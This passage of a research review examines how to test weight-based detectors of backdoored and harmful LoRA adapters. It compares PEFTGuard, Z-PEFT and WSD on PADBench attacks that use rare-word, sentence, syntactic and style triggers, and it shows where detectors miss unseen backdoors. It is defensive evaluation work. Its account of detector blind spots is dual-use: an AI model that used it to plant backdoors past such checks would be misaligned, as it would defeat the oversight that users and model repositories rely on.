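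A detector does not necessarily do worse on new attacks than on known ones. The detector built by Pitzalis and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.9986 on new adapters from conditions it had trained on. On a known attack in adapters of a rank it hadn't seen, it scored at least 0.96 when trained on that attack's other ranks, but 0.887 in one test with a more varied training set. On a new attack that shared its dataset with a known one, it scored 0.635. Its worst AUROC was 0.26, which means it usually ranked harmful adapters below harmless ones. That result came from a known attack in adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. Testing only on new attacks would not have revealed this failure.

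### Where a family ends

Whether an attack counts as new depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. Two ciphers that both replace each letter with another, and differ only in the replacement table, are the same attack with different keys. It is less clear whether a cipher that produces gibberish belongs in the same family as one that hides its message in ordinary-looking English. These are quite different problems for a content filter, since only the gibberish looks odd, but they may be much the same problem for a weight-based detector, because in both cases the fine-tuned model has learned a new way of writing.

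The same question arises with backdoor triggers. Pitzalis and colleagues use four backdoor methods on a set of news articles. The four triggers are an inserted sentence, rare words, a sentence structure and a writing style. They count these as four attacks, so by their count, leaving one out of training tests a detector on an unseen attack. But all four plant a hidden response to a trigger in the text, so they belong to one family under the definition used here. Success in that test would be good evidence that a detector works on new backdoors, but very little evidence that it works on ciphers or identity-shifting attacks.

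Defining attack families too narrowly can make a detector look better than it is, because attacks similar to the test attack stay in the training data. Fomin's prompts include two datasets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe classified 71.1% of these requests correctly when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when the whole category was held out, which removed both datasets from training. Results for the other attack categories changed by about a point or less, so the effect depends on how similar the members of a category are.

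Attack families are probably best defined by mechanism, since the mechanism is what an attacker chooses. The tester should fix the boundaries before seeing any scores, because afterwards they could be tempted to move them, for example by reclassifying an attack the detector missed. Where a boundary is debatable, the tester can run one test that holds out the single method and another that holds out the whole family.

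### A grid of sixty cells

Suppose a tester has 5 attacks, 4 datasets and 3 base models, and trains harmful fine-tunes for every combination, giving 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells. The tester holds out one attack, one dataset and one base model, and trains the detector only on the 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells that contain none of them. The other 36 cells fall into seven groups, according to which of the three held-out items they contain.

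| New component | Cells | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | Whether the detector catches a new attack in familiar surroundings |
| Dataset only | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 | Whether it catches known attacks on unfamiliar data |
| Base model only | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | Whether it catches known attacks on an unfamiliar model |
| Attack and dataset | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | Whether it catches a new attack on unfamiliar data |
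| Attack and base model | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | Whether it catches a new attack on an unfamiliar model |
| Dataset and base model | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | Whether it catches known attacks when all their surroundings are new |
| All three | 1 | Whether it copes when nothing is familiar |

So 26 cells are new in one respect, 9 in two and 1 in all three. New runs in the 24 training cells form an eighth group, which tests the detector on recipes it was trained on.

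A single average over these groups would not match the detection rate in any of them. In an invented example, the detector catches 90% of fine-tunes carrying a known attack, on any dataset and base model, and 20% of those carrying the new one. Of the 36 cells outside training, 24 have a known attack and 12 have the new one, so the average detection rate is 67%. Including new runs from the 24 training cells raises it to 76%. A provider who saw only these averages would not know that the detector misses 80% of fine-tunes carrying the new attack. The average would also change with the number of datasets and base models tested, even if the detector stayed the same.

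The cell with a new attack method, dataset and base model comes closest to what a repository faces when someone uploads an unfamiliar model. But the result from this one cell depends heavily on which attack, dataset and model the tester held out. If the detector fails there, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. The groups with one new component help identify the cause, and the groups with two are needed because changes can interact. For example, one of Fomin's probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out dataset when it read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, while a similar probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

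A detector can also pass one of these tests and fail another. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for attacks in recorded sessions of AI agents, using the agents' messages and their tools' operating-system calls. One detector, TabPFN, had an AUROC of 0.874 on attack families absent from its training. On known attack families in sessions from different agent software, its AUROC dropped to 0.662, though with a wide margin of error. They traced the drop to a feature that counted temporary files. The original software wrote temporary files in every session, but the replacement wrote none in 57% of its sessions. A detector of harmful fine-tunes could similarly depend on a quirk of one base model.

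The benign fine-tunes need their own grid of four datasets by three base models, which gives 12 cells. Six are available for training, two have only a new dataset, three have only a new base model, and one has both. Each group of harmful fine-tunes should be compared with benign ones that are new in the same way. For the six harmful cells where only the attack is new, the benign fine-tunes should be new runs of dataset and base model combinations used in training.

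Holding out an attack, a dataset and a base model together leaves only 40% of the harmful cells for training, and a detector may do badly simply because it had too few examples. If new attacks are the only concern, the tester can hold out one attack and train on all 48 cells of the other four. The tester can also rotate what is held out, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. A full rotation covers all 60 combinations of one attack, one dataset and one base model, and tests each cell once with all three new to the detector.

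Real collections often lack some combinations of attack method, dataset and base model. In Pitzalis and colleagues' tests across five base models, three models carried the same single attack at rank 256, while RoBERTa carried a different attack, on other data, at rank 16. Moving a detector from one of those three to RoBERTa would change the base model, attack, data and rank all at once. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore warn against reading their RoBERTa result as a comparison of base models alone.

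### How test information leaks into training

Holding out a cell doesn't help if information about it still reaches the detector, which often happens through shared source data. Two attacks built on the same news dataset contain many of the same ordinary examples, so the dataset isn't new even if the attack is. Datasets with different names can also overlap. Fomin compared the prompt datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. A tester who wants a new dataset should trace each dataset to its source and hold out everything derived from that source.

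Harmful prompts can leak in the same way. A laboratory with one good collection of harmful requests will naturally use it for every attack, including the backdoor and the cipher. A detector that uses activations or training data may then be detecting those requests rather than the attacks. The remedy is to split the collection before building anything, preferably by topic, and reserve some of the requests for the test attacks.

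Testers may also hold out the attacks but test on benign fine-tunes that the detector has already seen, which makes false alarms look rarer than they are. King and colleagues avoided this by using what they call matched-benign folds. They divided their attacks into seven families and held out each in turn, together with the benign sessions from the same hosts (the tool servers and built-in tools that had carried those attacks). The test for resource-exhaustion attacks, for instance, had 109 malicious sessions and 121 benign ones from the same hosts. It also had 188 sessions, counted as negatives, in which a malicious tool was present but never ran.

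Under this design, the seven results are not fully independent, because many hosts carried attacks from several families and the same benign session can appear in several tests. When a host's benign sessions are removed from the training set, attacks from other families on that host also appear to remain in it. A detector could then learn to associate that host with attacks, which would make the test harder than intended. For fine-tunes, the dataset and base model correspond to the host. A tester who wants either one to be new to the detector should remove every fine-tune that uses it from training, whether harmful or benign.

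Using the test attacks to choose a feature, a layer or a threshold is a subtler leak. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 63.1% of one held-out dataset correctly when it read layer 31, but only 14.2% when it read layer 25. Trying several layers and reporting the best would have greatly inflated the result on that dataset. For the comparison across models, Fomin chose layers by their average accuracy across the held-out datasets, so the held-out AUCs are probably a little too high and the true gaps a little larger than reported.

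Thresholds are even easier to get wrong. For their accuracy figures, Pitzalis and colleagues flag as many adapters as there are backdoored ones in the test set. They say that this measures how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from the others, and that nobody could do it in deployment. In the earlier threshold example, with ten invented fine-tunes, five of them harmful, flagging the five highest scores gives an accuracy of 80%, while the threshold of 0.45 set in advance flags none and gives 50%.

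Finally, a test set stops being unseen once it is published. PADBench, the collection of 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues released with PEFTGuard, is now training data for other detectors, including the one by Pitzalis and colleagues. Even if later researchers leave one of its attacks out of training, they may have read how earlier detectors did on that attack and chosen their features accordingly, which no split of the data can undo.

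### Nested validation

Nested validation lets a detector's makers choose settings without using the test attack. Suppose there are five attacks, A to E, and the tester holds out E. For each candidate setting, the makers train on A, B and C and test on D, then train on A, B and D and test on C, and continue until each of the four has been left out once. They pick the setting that did best across these trials, refit the detector on A to D and fix the threshold. Then they run it once on E. They repeat the whole procedure with each of the other attacks in E's place.

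The inner trials also have to leave out whole attacks. If the makers chose settings on a random split of A to D, they would favour whatever works best on known attacks, which may not work best on new ones. King and colleagues compared ten detectors and found that all of them did best with both kinds of evidence on random splits, but three did better with the operating-system calls alone on held-out attack families.

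With ten candidate settings, each outer attack requires 4 × 10 inner fits and one final fit, so all five attacks require 205 fits. After extracting the features, Pitzalis and colleagues needed 3.9 minutes to select features and fit their detector. At that rate, 205 fits would take about 13 hours. They gave PEFTGuard, which reads the raw weights, 24 hours per fit, so 205 fits of that length would take 205 days on one machine. Developers of slow detectors will have to consider fewer settings or fix them in advance.

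Nested validation also produces five slightly different detectors, one for each outer attack. Their results measure how well the method of building detectors works, and are only indirect evidence of how well the final detector, trained on all five attacks, will perform.

### Sequestered test sets

Nested validation relies on a detector's developers to follow the rules. It is stricter to have someone else keep the test set and run the detectors. The main precedent is TrojAI, a programme on backdoored models that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes blind evaluation on data withheld from the competing teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) explains that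 teams submitted their detectors as software containers and that the results went onto a public leaderboard.

Each leaderboard submission reveals a little about the hidden test data, because a team can keep whatever raises its score. NIST therefore kept a second hidden set for the first TrojAI round. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the organisers reported that several teams had also met the success criteria on that set, and concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the leaderboard's data. They also announced plans to publish both sets, so the next round needed new ones.

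The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) dealt with the same problem by limiting submissions. Teams could submit to a validation leaderboard five times a day, or about 450 times in the three months before the test phase opened. They could submit only five times in total on the final test set, according to the competition's *Tracks* page.

The limit matters more for small test sets. If 450 detectors guessed at random on a balanced set of 1,000 models, the best would probably score about 55%. On a set of 40, it would probably score above 70%.

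A hidden test set can contain the same kinds of attack as the training set. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the training, validation and test sets each had 1,000 networks divided evenly among the same four data sources, so the sequestered test set included no new data source. NIST warns that TrojAI leaderboard scores apply only to the specific dataset and don't show how well a detector works in general. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed in the TrojAI programme for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as language, and that adapting them took the teams significant work.

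For fine-tunes, a sequestered test would ideally include at least one attack family that the detector's makers don't know exists. An independent group would have to design its own attacks and keep them private. It can eventually publish them so that others can check its work, but it will then need new attacks for the next test.

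## Weight-based detectors tested on unseen backdoor attacks

Much of the evidence on whether weight-based detectors catch unseen attacks comes from PADBench, a public collection of benign and backdoored adapters. Two research groups have trained detectors on some of its attacks and tested them on others. The better detectors usually rank adapters with unseen backdoors above benign ones, but a threshold fitted on known attacks can still miss all of the backdoored adapters.

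### What PADBench contains

Sun and colleagues trained each adapter in PADBench on a random sample of a public dataset. For the backdoored adapters, they altered 5% of the training examples so that a trigger in the text always appears with the attacker's chosen answer. That answer is "World" for AG News, a set of news items that the model sorts into World, Sports, Business or Tech. It is "positive" for IMDB film reviews and "idiot" for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

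AG News and IMDB each have rank-256 Llama-2-7B adapters for four attacks. The last column gives the average share of triggered news items on which the attack worked.

| Attack | Trigger | Success on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare letter string such as "cf" or "mn", at a random place | 94.8% |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends | 96.9% |
| Syntactic | The text rephrased to open with a subordinate clause | 98.6% |
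| StyleBkd | The text rewritten in biblical style | 92.7% |

The backdoored and benign adapters are equally accurate on ordinary news items, at about 94%. The benign adapters are closely matched controls, with the same task, dataset and rank.

PADBench has two more attacks that make a model produce toxic text when it follows general instructions. The trigger is the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" in the Alpaca attack and a sentence that mentions Manchester United in the Hard attack.

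PADBench provides less evidence about new attacks than one might expect from its 13,300 adapters. Nearly all the cross-attack results come from the 1,250 AG News adapters, which include 250 for each of four attacks and 250 benign ones that all four attacks share. Much of the rest repeats one attack with different base models, adapter types or ranks.

Because the AG News attacks share benign adapters, moving a detector from one attack to another changes the backdoors but not the benign job. These tests therefore can't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms on unfamiliar benign jobs.

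### PEFTGuard and the raw weight update

PEFTGuard is a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes models as input. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) presented an earlier one, MNTD, which sends queries to a suspect model and classifies the model from its responses. Training adjusts the queries and the classifier together. To avoid assuming any particular attack, MNTD's designers trained it on models carrying attacks drawn from a broad distribution, a method they call jumbo learning.

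Sun and colleagues kept the idea of a meta-classifier but gave it the weights instead of responses to queries. PEFTGuard works in three steps:

1. For every layer, it computes ΔW = BA for the query and value matrices. These belong to the attention mechanism, through which a model combines information from different words.
2. It stacks all these updates into one block. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the block holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers.
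3. A convolutional layer, the kind of network layer common in image recognition, compresses the block. Fully connected layers then classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

On attacks it was trained on, PEFTGuard classifies Llama-2-7B adapters with 98.3% to 100% accuracy for every combination of dataset and attack. The split was 80% of adapters for training (including a few for validation) and 20% for testing. Training on 100 Hard adapters was enough for 97% accuracy.

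MNTD did worse than PEFTGuard on the same collection. On sentiment-classification adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, its accuracy was 88%, against 99% for PEFTGuard. On Llama-2-7B adapters with the Hard attack, its accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, against 100% for PEFTGuard. Both detectors had trained on the attack they were tested on, so this result reflects MNTD's suitability for text generation more than its approach to unknown attacks.

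PEFTGuard's convolutional layer seems to matter a great deal. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with one that averages neighbouring weights, accuracy on AG News fell from 98.3% to 50% and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.742. Averaging blurs the fine pattern of the update, so PEFTGuard probably relies on that pattern. If the pattern differs from one attack to the next, PEFTGuard may miss attacks it was not trained on.

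### Spectral statistics

A detector can instead summarise the update without its fine detail, usually starting from singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a strength called its singular value, written from largest to smallest as σ₁, σ₂ and so on. An adapter of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values for each matrix it changes.

A simple backdoor may leave a concentrated update, which would show up as one large singular value. The table gives the main statistics for two invented updates, one spread out and one concentrated. Each has four singular values that add up to 10.

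| Statistic | Formula | Spread: 4, 3, 2, 1 | Concentrated: 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σσᵢ²) | 5.48 | 7.21 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.88 | 1.06 |
| Excess kurtosis | mean of (σᵢ − μ)⁴ / variance² − 3 | −1.36 | −0.67 |

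Here μ is the mean of the singular values and the logarithm is natural. The concentrated update has lower entropy, effective rank and stable rank because most of its strength lies in one direction. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used five of these statistics: the leading singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis. (They took the kurtosis over the entries of ΔW, not over the singular values.) Their detector added up the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices at layer 21 and computed the five numbers from the sum. It then compared each number with its mean and standard deviation over 400 benign adapters:

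z = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

A logistic regression set the weights for combining the five results into one score, giving kurtosis and concentration over 80% of the total weight. This version wrongly flagged one of 50 benign test adapters and missed two of 50 poisoned ones.

The current version of the paper, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, keeps the four matrices separate, which gives the signature of twenty numbers. The detector correctly classified all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned test adapters in each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, though only with the triggers used for calibration. Later work calls the detector WSD, for weight-space detection.

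An experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that the signature would appear in every backdoor. Their backdoors make the model output a fixed word, such as "HACKED". They listed the twenty vocabulary items most promoted by the strongest direction in the update to the output matrix, and recorded the fixed word's rank in that list, or 21 if it was missing. The average rank was 21 for benign adapters. For poisoned adapters it was 20.35 at 1% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

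So in the more heavily poisoned adapters, the strongest direction partly represents the attacker's word. An AG News backdoor in PADBench adds no such foreign word, because every benign adapter also learns to give its target answer, "World". Its update could therefore look ordinary by these measures.

### Z-PEFT and separate attention heads

Z-PEFT is a compromise between using a billion raw numbers and using twenty summary statistics. A model's attention matrices consist of blocks called heads, which work in parallel. Pitzalis and colleagues suspected that a backdoor might alter only some heads, in which case a statistic computed over a whole matrix could miss it.

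The rows of B that belong to head h form a smaller matrix Bₕ, so the update to that head is

ΔWₕ = BₕA.

Z-PEFT computes the singular values of this block and reduces them to sixteen numbers. Eight are the largest singular values. The other eight are the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy, effective rank, stable rank, excess kurtosis, the sum of the singular values and the sum of their squares. Z-PEFT does this for the query update, the value update and their sum, in every head of every layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, so each adapter yields 32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 numbers.

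The method computes the singular values of the large update matrix ΔWₕ without building it. It factors Bₕ as QᵦRᵦ and the transpose of A as QₐRₐ, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by such a matrix doesn't change singular values, so ΔWₕ has the same singular values as the much smaller matrix RᵦRₐᵀ, apart from extra zeros. Z-PEFT then standardises the features and fits a logistic regression with a penalty that discourages large coefficients.

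Pitzalis and colleagues expected these summaries to transfer better than raw weights because they give a classifier less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one trigger. But they chose the penalty size by cross-validation that held out individual adapters rather than whole attacks, which may have slightly hurt transfer.

On the AG News attacks it was trained on, Z-PEFT had AUROCs between 0.983 and 1.000 when the training set covered many configurations. That is about as good as PEFTGuard, so a defender can't choose between the two based on results on known attacks.

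### Training on one attack and testing on another

Both groups trained detectors on one AG News attack and tested them on each of the other three. The table shows the accuracy and AUROC that Sun and colleagues reported for PEFTGuard and the AUROCs that Pitzalis and colleagues reported for Z-PEFT.

| Training attack | Test attack | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUROC | Z-PEFT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
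| InsertSent | RIPPLES | 54.3% | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| InsertSent | Syntactic | 54.3% | 0.892 | 0.917 |
| InsertSent | StyleBkd | 64.3% | 0.965 | 0.882 |
| RIPPLES | InsertSent | 50.0% | 0.670 | 0.903 |
| RIPPLES | Syntactic | 50.0% | 0.722 | 0.776 |
| RIPPLES | StyleBkd | 50.0% | 0.662 | 0.894 |
| Syntactic | InsertSent | 61.3% | 0.845 | 0.880 |
| Syntactic | RIPPLES | 56.7% | 0.828 | 0.601 |
| Syntactic | StyleBkd | 95.3% | 0.986 | 0.959 |
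| StyleBkd | InsertSent | 50.0% | 0.718 | 0.952 |
| StyleBkd | RIPPLES | 50.0% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| StyleBkd | Syntactic | 50.0% | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PEFTGuard's accuracy was exactly 50% in six of the twelve pairs, although its AUROC in those pairs ranged from 0.66 to 0.85. The test sets are half benign and half backdoored, so a detector that gives every adapter the same label scores 50%.

All six failures come from detectors trained on RIPPLES or StyleBkd. On the attack they were trained on, these detectors classified every test adapter correctly, both benign and backdoored. The benign adapters are the same for all four attacks, so the detectors presumably labelled them benign again. If so, their 50% accuracy means they labelled every backdoored adapter benign too.

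When PEFTGuard was trained on StyleBkd and tested on Syntactic, for example, its AUROC was 0.849, yet it seems to have flagged none of the backdoored adapters. These adapters generally scored higher than benign ones, but still below the threshold fitted to StyleBkd. Training on InsertSent and testing on StyleBkd led to a milder form of the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.965 but an accuracy of only 64%.

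A threshold set from benign scores alone would probably catch many of these missed backdoors, but fewer for the detector trained on RIPPLES, whose AUROCs were only 0.66 to 0.72.

Z-PEFT's average AUROC over the twelve pairs was 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, and Z-PEFT did better in eight pairs. Individual results varied by far more than the difference between these averages. Z-PEFT's ranged from 0.601 to 0.996, and both extremes involve the Syntactic attack, one in training and the other in testing.

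Transfer isn't symmetrical, either. A Z-PEFT detector trained on RIPPLES scored 0.776 on Syntactic, while one trained on Syntactic scored only 0.601 on RIPPLES. A tester who assumed both directions work equally well could be badly wrong.

### Why WSD's low scores are hard to interpret

Pitzalis and colleagues also ran WSD on the twelve pairs, and its average AUROC was 0.479, slightly worse than chance. WSD also did badly when the training and test adapters carried the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. Because WSD can't recognise even the attacks it trained on, these results don't measure how well it transfers to unseen ones.

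The comparison also put WSD at a disadvantage. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that produces five numbers, like the first version, whereas the current one uses twenty. PADBench supplies only the query and value updates, so it lacks half of the matrices that the current version reads.

The adapters also differed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues settled on layer 21 and rank 16 in experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, whereas the AG News adapters belong to a different model and have rank 256. In the first version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argued that extra rank lets a backdoor blend into the rest of the update. They later found only a modest effect. The separability score, an average of several measures scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32, and they did not test higher ranks.

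Any of these differences, or the ordinary target answer "World", could explain the failure. A fair test would recalibrate the twenty-number version, with a newly chosen layer, on adapters that include all four matrices. WSD scored perfectly on its own test set and near chance on PADBench, which shows that a spectral signature found in one collection of backdoors may be absent from another, but not whether the attack or the adapter settings made the difference.

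### Leaving out one attack of four

A real defender would train on every available attack, not just one, so both groups trained detectors on three AG News attacks and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the AUROC for each held-out attack, with two entries for PEFTGuard.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, fused | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
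| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues found Z-PEFT about ten points ahead of the version of PEFTGuard they retrained themselves, but that retraining was limited. A single adapter takes up about 4 GiB in PEFTGuard's format, so holding all 850 training adapters in memory would have required about 3.3 TiB. They had to load adapters from disk one at a time, and PEFTGuard had completed just under three passes over the data when the 24-hour limit ran out.

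This PEFTGuard was probably undertrained. On each of the four held-out attacks, it did worse than the best of Sun and colleagues' detectors trained on just one other attack. On StyleBkd, for instance, it scored 0.884 after training on three attacks, while a PEFTGuard trained on Syntactic alone scored 0.986.

Sun and colleagues had already published a stronger version, shown in the "fused" column. They added contrastive learning, which trains the network to form similar internal representations of adapters with the same label, whichever attack they carry, and different representations of adapters with opposite labels. They then trained three such models on the same data and averaged their parameters. The fused version matches or beats Z-PEFT on three of the four held-out attacks.

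The two groups ran separate experiments, so a difference of a point or two means little. Still, the fused results weaken the case that raw weights transfer badly. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is speed. Training took about half an hour in total, and screening the test adapters took about 14 minutes, against 1.2 hours for PEFTGuard. For a repository with thousands of uploads, that speed may matter more than two points of AUROC.

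The fused PEFTGuard compares better with Z-PEFT on accuracy than on AUROC. Its accuracy on the held-out attacks was between 90% and 95%, apparently with the classifier's ordinary cut-off. Z-PEFT's was between 89% and 97%, but its threshold was set using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. Z-PEFT's accuracy with a threshold set in advance is unknown, and could drop as low as the 50% in six of the PEFTGuard results.

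### What fusion changed, and what it may have leaked

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the fused method and tested each version on the Syntactic attack. For the first four rows, they trained the detector on the other three attacks.

| Training attacks | Models averaged | Contrastive learning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | Yes | 91% | 0.993 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 2 | Yes | 85% | 0.988 |
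| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 1 | Yes | 68% | 0.972 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | No | 74% | 0.936 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | 3 | Yes | 59% | 0.973 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | Yes | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | 3 | Yes | 50% | 0.815 |

With contrastive learning, a single model already ranked the adapters nearly perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.972. Averaging the parameters of three models raised the AUROC to 0.993 and accuracy from 68% to 91%. This fusion mostly helped by moving the scores of unseen backdoors to the right side of the threshold. It's unclear why averaging parameters should do this, and it may not do so for another attack. The fused versions were also sometimes less accurate on known attacks, with accuracies between 93% and 100%, compared with at least 98.3% for the ordinary PEFTGuard.

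This experiment may also mean that Syntactic was not really held out. If Sun and colleagues used the experiment to choose contrastive learning or three models, they chose the design partly for its performance on the test attack, and the result of 0.993 is too optimistic. The other three results are less vulnerable to this problem. But Sun and colleagues had seen how PEFTGuard transferred between all four attacks before they designed the improvement, so strictly speaking, none of the four was fully held out.

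The bottom three rows allow a cleaner comparison because each detector trained on two attacks and only the pair differed. With StyleBkd in the training set, the AUROC on Syntactic was about 0.97. With only RIPPLES and InsertSent, it was 0.815, and accuracy fell to 50%. StyleBkd and Syntactic both rewrite the entire text, while RIPPLES and InsertSent only add to it. So PEFTGuard seems to detect Syntactic well largely when it has trained on StyleBkd, the attack most similar to it.

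That reading needs some caution, since the plain PEFTGuard trained on InsertSent alone scored 0.892 on Syntactic. Adding RIPPLES to the training data may have lowered the score, or chance may account for part of the difference. But Z-PEFT shows a similar pattern. Its AUROC averaged 0.978 for transfer between the two rewriting attacks, in either direction, and 0.847 for transfer between a rewriting attack and an inserting one. Similarity helped little for the two inserting attacks, where transfer averaged 0.866.

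Leaving out one attack at a time therefore makes Syntactic and StyleBkd look easier to detect than they might be if their kind of trigger were unfamiliar. Holding out both rewriting attacks together, and then both inserting attacks, would be more informative, though it would still only test new methods within the backdoor family.

### Does a wider training set help?

Pitzalis and colleagues tested whether a detector transfers better after training on more kinds of adapter. They trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of four datasets, six attacks, five adapter types and ranks from 8 to 2,048, leaving out one configuration at a time. The table compares the resulting AUROCs for the AG News attacks with those from the narrower training sets.

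| Held-out attack | One other attack, range | One other attack, mean | Three other attacks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.880–0.952 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| RIPPLES | 0.601–0.872 | 0.767 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Syntactic | 0.776–0.996 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| StyleBkd | 0.882–0.959 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Pitzalis and colleagues compare the wider training sets with the best result from a single attack, and find no overall gain from training on three attacks. That standard seems too strict, because a defender facing an unknown attack can't tell which known attack will transfer best to it. The mean single-attack result is a fairer comparison. By that measure, training on three attacks helped in every case, with the largest gain on RIPPLES.

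Expanding the training set from three attacks to the full mixture did not consistently improve detection. RIPPLES and StyleBkd improved by about one point each, while InsertSent and Syntactic got worse. The mixture should also have made the test easier, because leaving out RIPPLES on AG News could still leave RIPPLES on IMDB in the training set. In that case, the last column measures detection of a known attack on another dataset.

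More varied training data can make a detector worse. When Z-PEFT was trained on the Hard attack at every rank except 256 and tested on it at rank 256, its AUROC was 0.9999. When it was trained on the whole mixture, its AUROC on the same attack at the same rank was 0.887. Logistic regression fits one coefficient per feature, so if a feature indicates a backdoor in one configuration and the absence of one in another, the coefficient has to be a compromise. A more flexible classifier might avoid this loss, though it could also overfit more easily.

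An analysis of which features drive Z-PEFT's predictions fits this explanation. The detector relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for RIPPLES, and on stable rank for the Hard attack in AdaLoRA adapters. No single layer or head was consistently important across attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that the detector combines several signs and does not rely on a universal mark of a backdoor. A new attack will then be easy to detect if it leaves some of the same signs as the training attacks.

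Z-PEFT's lowest AUROC on any attack held out of the mixture was 0.635, on Alpaca. Alpaca is also the most clearly novel of these attacks, because no other configuration contains it. Its adapters aren't inherently hard to detect, since Z-PEFT separated them perfectly from benign ones when Alpaca was in the training set.

The Alpaca attack has much in common with the training attacks. Its trigger is a single strange word, much like those of RIPPLES, and it makes the model produce toxic text, as the Hard attack does. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the poor result to Alpaca's distinct style of attack, but these similarities make that explanation less convincing. An imbalance in the training set may be the cause instead. With Alpaca left out, 13 of the 22 remaining configurations use the Hard attack, so the detector may have learned mostly what separates Hard adapters from benign ones. Retraining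 with far fewer Hard adapters would test this explanation.

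## Tests across training methods, adapter types and base models

The tests on AG News changed the attack but kept nearly everything else the same, including the base model and the type of adapter. Someone who uploads an adapter chooses all of these, and changing them can make a detector fail even on an attack it was trained on. In three experiments, detectors reportedly ranked harmful adapters as less suspicious than harmless ones, although one of those results is doubtful.

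### A detector trained on preference-tuned adapters

Paul fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before making 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some came from supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Here, the favoured answer was the one human raters had rejected.

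A third group involved no training. Paul instead wrote steering vectors into the LoRA matrices. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that makes some behaviour, such as refusing a request, more or less common.

| Category | Adapters | How they were made |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised training on answers that raters preferred |
| Reversed harmlessness | 8 | DPO that favours the more harmful answer |
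| Reversed helpfulness | 6 | DPO that favours the less helpful answer |
| Steered | 10 | Steering vectors, six against refusal and four for sycophancy |

The other four adapters came from a pilot study.

The detector is a logistic regression on features of the query and value updates in all 28 layers. Some features measure the size of the update and others the spread of its singular values, as in the spectral detectors for backdoors. A third set compares the strongest directions in each update with those of an average healthy adapter. These direction features mattered most, with an average coefficient ten times that of the spread features and thirty times that of the size features.

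The detector, trained on 23 adapters and tested on 11, separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.00). It also scored 1.00 on every pairing of the four categories, excluding the sycophancy adapters, which Paul kept for a later test.

Paul then trained a detector on only healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steered ones. The AUROC was 0.00 for both the adapters steered against refusal and those steered towards sycophancy.

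### What a fully reversed ranking means

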